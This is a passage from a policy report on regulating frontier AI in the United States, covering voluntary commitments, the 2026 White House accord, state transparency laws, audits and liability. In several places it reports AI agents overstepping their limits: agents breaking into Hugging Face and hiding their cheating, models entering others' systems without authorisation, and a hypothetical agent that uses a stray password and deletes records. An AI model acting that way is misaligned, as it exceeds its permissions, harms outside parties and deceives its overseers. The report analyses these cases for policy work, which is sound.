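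Industry supplied about half of the institutional comments, although nobody had selected the commenters. This is close to its share of Leach's witnesses by the middle count. Committee chairs' choices are therefore not the only cause of industry's prominence, since companies also have more staff and more reason to write submissions. The consultation and the hearings differed more in the presence of advocacy groups, which made up over a third of the organisations in the consultation but were nearly absent from Blumenthal's six hearings.

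Inviting public comment does not guarantee commenters influence either. Individuals sent most of the comments, but agencies weigh arguments and evidence rather than the number of comments, so a detailed submission from a company's lawyers can matter more than hundreds of short letters. The agency's March 2024 report recommended that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems. The agency had no power to require them itself, and Congress has not required them.

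## Voluntary commitments by companies

Congress has never required independent tests of frontier models, but two presidents have persuaded developers to commit to some. Joe Biden's White House obtained eight commitments in 2023, and Donald Trump's obtained four more in 2026. All are voluntary, so breaking one carries no legal penalty of its own.

A voluntary commitment differs from a contract, in which each side gives the other something and a court can order compensation for a breach. The White House paid the companies nothing and gave nobody a right to sue. A commitment also differs from a standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how to do something and leaves companies, customers or legislators to adopt it. A law applies to every company within its scope, including those that would never have made a commitment.

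### How a promise can still bind

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may lose customers, staff and the trust of officials, but only if someone outside the company can find out.

Deception law covers some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A developer could face a case if it falsely told customers that outside experts had tested its model. A promise to "advance privacy" probably wouldn't lead to a case, because it is too vague to establish what would count as breaking it.

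Investors have similar protection against false statements. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor, a leader of Trump's AI task force, and other officials expect outside audits and reports to company boards to have severe consequences under securities law. They presumably reason that once an auditor has told directors about a serious fault, the directors cannot safely tell investors that all is well. That might work for a fault large enough to move the share price, but securities law compensates investors, not the owner of a computer that a model breaks into.

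A government agency that buys AI can also write a company's promise into the purchase contract and cancel the contract if the company breaks it. This works only for companies that want to sell to the government.

Fear of a stricter law can also lead companies to keep their voluntary commitments, if the legislature seems likely to act. That threat was weak in Congress in autumn 2026 because the House Speaker and the president both opposed new restrictions.

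### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed voluntary commitments on AI in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but no company withdrew its commitments.

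The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those existing models. Under a literal reading, a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the promises never covered. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Some of the eight promises were much easier to check than others. The scores in this table come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises.

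| Promise | What an outsider could check | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, partly with outside experts | Whether outsiders took part, but not how much testing is enough | 35% |
| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | Membership of a forum, but rarely what members tell each other | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | Very little, since details could help a thief | 23% |
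| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists and covers AI | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | Whether the company marks its output | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Nearly all of it | 64% |
| Study risks to society and empower safety teams | Whether a team exists, but not whether managers listen to it | 55% |
| Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | Whether projects exist, but not whether the promise led to them | 35% |

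### What the compliance study found

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. For example, they split the promise on societal risks into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point on an indicator if it had published enough evidence itself by 31 December 2024; leaks and press reports did not count.

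Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements. The two had agreed on 75.6 percent, which is only moderately good because about half the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
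|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all 16 was 53 percent. (The paper contradicts itself on a few figures. Its text puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37 percent each, and its abstract gives 17 percent for the security of model weights instead of 23. The gap on weights is exactly the three points that the detailed results give Palantir. The overall average only comes out right with those points included, so the tables here use the detailed results.)

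Early signatories scored higher in the study, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association. These are nearly the same finding, since the first seven signatories were the forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection signed as early as the others but scored 37 percent, so signing early probably matters less than being a large developer with staff to write safety documents.

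The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any promise. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

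The study's biggest limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that future commitments set specific goals, suit each company's business, and come with regular public reports on progress.

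A high score did not guarantee safety either. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models, but the Hugging Face breach happened during the kind of test it had promised to run. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first break-ins and that executives had dismissed them, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The missed point did little to distinguish OpenAI, though, because 14 of the 16 companies missed it.

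### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the second set of promises at the White House on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the accord was Zuckerberg's idea. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that it grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg, whose company the accord was supposed to restrain, circulated the first draft, and Huang helped gather support for it. Administration officials reportedly also contributed to the text.

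The whole document is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control and audit:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
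2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies already check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors follow detailed standards, publish an opinion, and answer to a regulator that can punish them. The accord includes no comparable standard for safety audits, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. An outsider trying to repeat the 2025 study could confirm that a company had hired an auditor but could learn little else.

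Still, having an auditor is an improvement on 2023, when most of the companies' promises included no outside checks. The line about hacking responds to specific failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both companies train their own models and had signed the earlier commitments in 2023. Only five of the 16 companies that made those commitments signed the accord.

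### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

A few days later Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate his administration's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Kupor, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Andrew Ferguson. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine a company or block a model itself.

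*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force's first action came about because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. On 15 October, the force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

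*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton helps run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

In early December the force met the six signatories and agreed the dates that the accord had lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

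| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

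Most of these commitments are easy to check, which is an improvement on a pledge to "advance privacy". But the audit itself has no deadline, so a company can meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models. The board meeting is only an aim. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so six companies could each comply with a different set.

### Self-regulation and the law

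One argument for starting with voluntary commitments is speed. The accord took about a week from dinner conversation to signature, while California's first law on frontier developers came more than two years after the 2023 commitments. Curi reports Kupor's view that a fixed regulatory scheme based on what officials know today would have unintended consequences. On this argument, companies try out practices first, and legislators later require the ones that work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text allows for this, saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in time.

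Critics of voluntary commitments fear that they will prevent legislation. Officials can point to the commitments when voters are worried, and opponents of a bill can argue that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Companies that help write their own commitments will also tend to choose ones they can easily keep.

Events after 2023 lend some support to each side. In October 2023, Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, which made part of the voluntary commitments mandatory until Trump revoked the order. California and New York later wrote some of the promised disclosures into law. Voluntary commitments evidently don't rule out legislation. It is less clear that they helped, since legislators may have acted because they didn't trust the companies' promises.

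Congress passed no law on frontier safety, but a divided government and the lack of an agreed text might explain that even without the companies' promises. Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's safety bill on the day of the 2026 accord, which suggests the accord played a part, but Cruz had wanted lighter regulation long before then.

Companies' promises probably matter less than the intentions of the officials who collect them. Biden's officials followed the promises they collected with a binding order. Trump's officials have mostly treated their accord with AI developers as the policy itself, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the country would stick to self-regulation. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

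In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a formal self-regulatory organisation that sets safety standards. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. He thinks nobody would trust six companies to define safety for themselves, so he would also include public-interest groups, government laboratories, and banks and hospitals that use AI.

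Wider membership would help, but the AI companies would still lack the legal backing that the stockbrokers' body has. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to such an organisation, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules, and the organisation can fine members or expel them from the business. A developer that disliked an AI version could leave it. The comparison with finance is weak unless new legislation backs the AI body, and Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether it should.

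### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It made a related pledge to governments in Seoul in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

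In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Defenders of self-regulation can say that the company revised its promise openly when circumstances changed, and did so faster than a legislature could have amended a statute. Critics can answer that it gave up the promise just as its models were becoming capable enough to make a pause a real possibility. Both descriptions are fair. But Anthropic's own argument weakens the case for relying on promises alone, because it implies that a company cannot be expected to keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage to rivals who are not bound by it. Amodei has continued to call for slower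 development across the industry.

The company faced no legal penalty, and any loss of reputation did not stop investors. By late September, its draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu, who cited Reuters.

The 2026 accord is much easier to keep. An auditor and a board committee cost a frontier developer very little, so most signatories will probably have both by the end of January. The harder case would be an auditor finding a serious fault shortly before a profitable release. The accord commits the company to fix the fault, but not to delay the release until it has.

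## Transparency and reporting rules

The companies that signed the September 2026 accord agreed to hire outside auditors, but the accord does not require them to publish the findings. A transparency rule can make publication a legal duty. Such rules require developers to publish or report safety practices, test results or incidents, but mostly leave them free to decide how much risk to take. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency rules for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

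### Four duties and a check on them

People use "transparency" for four duties that work quite differently.

A developer may have to publish a safety policy, which most of the statutes call a "framework". It states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might run a kind of test the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which novices try to carry out a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. The policy would state how much improvement with the model is too much, and what protections the company would add in that case.

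Under a duty to report test results, developers tell the government what a particular model can do. If the reports are confidential, they can include details that would help an attacker, but the public learns nothing from them.

Developers file incident reports after something goes wrong, such as a theft of model weights. After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Andy Kim said policymakers lacked a count of incidents. They would have one if every developer had to file these reports.

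An outside audit gives someone other than the developer access to the developer's records and staff. Some auditors check only whether a company has followed its own policy, so a company with a weak policy can easily pass. Others also judge whether the policy is good enough.

All four duties depend heavily on the company's honesty. Employees may know about a bad test result that managers left out of a report, and whistleblower protection stops the employer from punishing them for disclosing it. OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings from staff before the 2026 break-ins, and a protected route to a regulator would have given those staff another option.

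### Biden's reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created only a duty to report to the government. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular information from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour.

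Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order set no penalty, but anyone who wilfully ignores a requirement under that law can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for a year. Critics thought it was a stretch to apply a defence law to commercial software.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

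### California, New York and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York more or less followed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it.

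The amendments to New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of its text with language from California's law. Earlier drafts had included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final law has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalties had been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York cut them to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. It also let a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

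In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 went further on audits than either state. Lori Trahan has since published a revised version without her original co-author, Jay Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws but still relies on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies authorised to check whether a developer meets safety requirements. The details below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

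| | Biden's order | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any with a model above 10^26 operations | Any with a model above 10^26; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Any with a model above 10^26; more duties for "large" and "very large" developers |
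| Safety policy | None | Publish and follow; review yearly; explain major changes within 30 days | Publish and follow | As in California, starting a year after enactment |
| Test results | To the Commerce Department | Publish by the day of release; report risks from internal use to the state every three months | Publish by the day of release | As in California, with the internal-use reports going to the Commerce Department |
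| Incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly for large developers; continuous for very large ones |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | None in the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day for the duties above; $10 million for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |
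| Status | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to regulators or to their employer. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem would have to rely on the state's general employment law. The protection also doesn't cover warnings to journalists, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI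 staff gave in September 2026. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Trahan and Obernolte's first draft, in June 2026, would have extended protection against retaliation nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July bill left this out. Senator Chuck Grassley's separate bill on AI whistleblowers may be the reason, but the omission weakens the rest of the FRONTIER Act, because an auditor is much more likely to find a hidden test result if someone inside the company can safely mention it.

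### Whether the Hugging Face breach would count

A company's duty to report an incident depends on how the law defines one. In California, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report a loss of control to California.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception need not injure anyone, but it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Painter testified that the agents hid their cheating. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking and not trying to provoke deception. It is harder to say whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and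 OpenAI would make that judgment first.

The FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control, harmful or not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft also differed from the state laws in this way. This broader scope is better for learning from near misses, which usually hurt no one. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could decide that its agents had merely misunderstood their task and that it had nothing to report. The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer could delay it by investigating slowly.

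### The threshold problem

All four rules start from 10^26 operations, and many important models fall below that. By the usual estimate, the main training stage of a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also count later training stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). This developer could therefore use up to 4 × 10^25 operations on those stages without exceeding the threshold.

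In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He also said that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, which suggests that a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own count.

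A company with even one model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, but it has to publish test results only for its "frontier models", which don't include models below the threshold. If Kaplan counts operations the way the statutes do, Anthropic could legally release one of the most capable models in the world without publishing a report on it. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so the gap matters more for companies that would rather not publish them.

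Better methods widen the gap every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate held steadily, a level of capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would take:

- 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year
- 2.8 × 10^24 after two
- 4.6 × 10^23 after three

The real rate probably varies by task and model size, so these figures are only a rough guide. Even a much slower rate would leave a fixed threshold badly out of date within a few years.

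The July FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. The sponsors presumably, and reasonably, wanted to spare ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But the bill also requires the regulator to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) anticipates this problem in its findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

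#### Revenue and capability as alternatives

New York first defined a large developer by computation and then switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue test doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve. It also exempts universities and most start-ups.

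A company's revenue does not measure how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training, and sold nothing would not count as large under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, because each sets a minimum revenue. It would not have to provide a safety policy or quarterly reports on internal use. If it never released a model and used its systems only to build better ones, it would have few obligations beyond reporting incidents, even though people worried about recursive self-improvement fear this situation most. Congress could close this gap by dropping the FRONTIER Act's revenue test and keeping its spending test.

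Legislators could instead define covered models by their capabilities, as Trump's Order 14409 does for its voluntary reviews. This definition comes closest to the concern behind the rules. But a developer can't know before training whether its model will qualify, and a test can miss an ability that appears later, when users give the model better tools. Outsiders also have trouble disputing the result when the assessment is classified, as it is under Order 14409.

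No single criterion serves every purpose, but they can be used in sequence. Spending could determine which developers must test their models, and the test results could determine what else those developers must do. Computation would still be useful as an early warning about a particular model, since a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

### The case for disclosure

A disclosure requirement is probably the easiest binding rule for companies to follow, since several leading developers already publish safety policies and test results. It doesn't delay a release or require legislators to know which precautions work. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety policies, even though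 governments have otherwise lost interest in regulating frontier AI.

Disclosure also helps with every stricter option. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can compare the developer's published precautions with those of its rivals. An official approving a release needs to know which tests find real dangers, and disclosure can help show this. If legislators are unsure whether they need either liability or licensing, several years of incident reports would be better evidence than more testimony from executives.

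### Vague documents, secrets and conduct

Critics of disclosure rules mainly object that companies will write vague disclosures, that publication will expose secrets, and that nobody will behave differently.

Requiring companies to follow their own safety policies gives their lawyers a reason to put little in them. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of a month of testing. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's published policy required. OpenAI denied it and said the policy's wording was ambiguous. If that defense works, companies have a reason to write unclear policies. SB 53 lists the subjects a policy must cover but mostly leaves the level of protection to the company. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department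 set minimum requirements for these policies, which would help if the requirements were specific.

A full account of how a model finds software flaws could help criminals, so both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from what they publish. The federal bill makes them justify each removal and send the government the complete version. Removals also make it easier to hide embarrassing facts, and an outside reader usually can't tell whether a missing passage was sensitive or just embarrassing.

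In October 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

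Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. This supports the critics, but it supports the case for outside review even more. METR could correct the impression because Anthropic had made a specific claim and let outsiders see material behind it. A less open company could have refused to share such material, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required it to.

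It's harder to say whether disclosure changes conduct. A company must follow its published policy, but it can also rewrite that policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that wants to weaken its safeguards needs only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small. It is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which California treats a developer as large, and far less than a market leader could lose by delaying a release. The FRONTIER Act has heavier, daily penalties, so a month-long reporting violation could cost $30 million.

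The state laws are too new for their enforcement to settle the matter. New York's duties have not begun, and California's have applied for less than a year. California's emergency services office is due to start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027. If the first summary shows very few, legislators will have to work out whether few occurred or the definition excluded most of them.

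### Audits required by law

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety policy. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their policies and practices were good enough, including for models they used only internally.

The second process would work roughly like this:

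1. At least every six months, the organisation sends its assessment to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults.
3. The organisation has seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer reports to the department and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

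If the organisation later finds that an earlier favourable judgement no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

The bill sets an odd standard, under which a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model could pass with expected benefits of $11 billion. An auditor has no reliable way to estimate either figure, and a very useful model could pass with a risk that most people would find appalling. A fixed limit on the risk of death, like the one Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power, would at least not rise with a model's expected benefits.

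Auditors may also be lenient with a client who chooses and pays them. The bill requires licensed organisations to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The department could revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems only if officials are willing to revoke licences when there are few other qualified auditors.

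The government could do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal that depended on private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. With so few, government testing might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry. But it requires a capable agency, and the government's existing testing centre kept losing leaders through much of 2026.

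Even the private system needs competent officials to run it. The July bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write rules for safety policies, for licensing auditors, and for deciding which model changes require a new assessment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill does little more than create the post, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts.

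The bill also protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue these organisations only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But under the bill, a careless auditor would risk its licence and owe victims nothing, so victims would have to seek compensation from the developer.

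## Liability for harm

Liability law determines when someone who causes harm has to pay for it. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case, and it already applies to AI companies. Legislators disagree about whether people harmed by AI systems should be able to get compensation more easily than other victims, and for which kinds of harm.

### What a victim must prove

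Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent to compare its suppliers' prices, which is a lawful task. One supplier keeps its prices behind a login page. The agent finds a password left in public code, logs in, and deletes the supplier's order records while looking for the price list. The supplier loses $3 million. Nobody at the wholesaler or the agent's developer intended this.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The supplier would have to prove that the developer (or the wholesaler) owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused a loss the law compensates. Some judges apply Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Under that rule, a developer would look careless if it went without monitoring software that cost $2 million a year and could be expected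 to prevent $5 million in harm from break-ins. The supplier would want the developer's test results, which might show that the agent had used stray passwords before. After the Hugging Face breach, a developer would struggle to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable. But many courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and it is uncertain whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

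A product liability claimant must show that a product was defective when it left its maker and that the defect caused the harm. A defect can be a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning. For a design claim, many states require evidence of a reasonable and safer alternative, such as an agent that asks before using a password nobody gave it. This test is close to asking whether the developer was careful. Bystanders can sue, so the supplier could bring a claim without having bought the agent. The supplier might lose because the agent is software, which courts have often treated as a service rather than a product. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

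Under strict liability, the supplier would only have to prove that the agent caused the loss, and the developer's precautions would be no defence. Courts reserve this rule for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, so a legislature would probably have to extend it to AI agents.

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees is hard to apply to the wholesaler and its agent. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Hacking law has a similar gap. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but only over intentional access.

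Under a California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, connects both this law and the federal hacking statute with the Hugging Face breach. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case.

A lawsuit over that breach may clarify some of this, though not who pays. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that it had violated the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Since the group did not own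 the computers, the court may first have to decide whether the group can sue.

### California's SB 1047

The longest legislative fight over liability for frontier AI took place in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, wherever the developer was based, as long as it did business in California. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million.

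The bill was about "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by an autonomous model that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and other harms of similar severity. A developer had to:

1. Write a safety and security protocol before training, and be able to shut the model down completely.
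2. Assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it.
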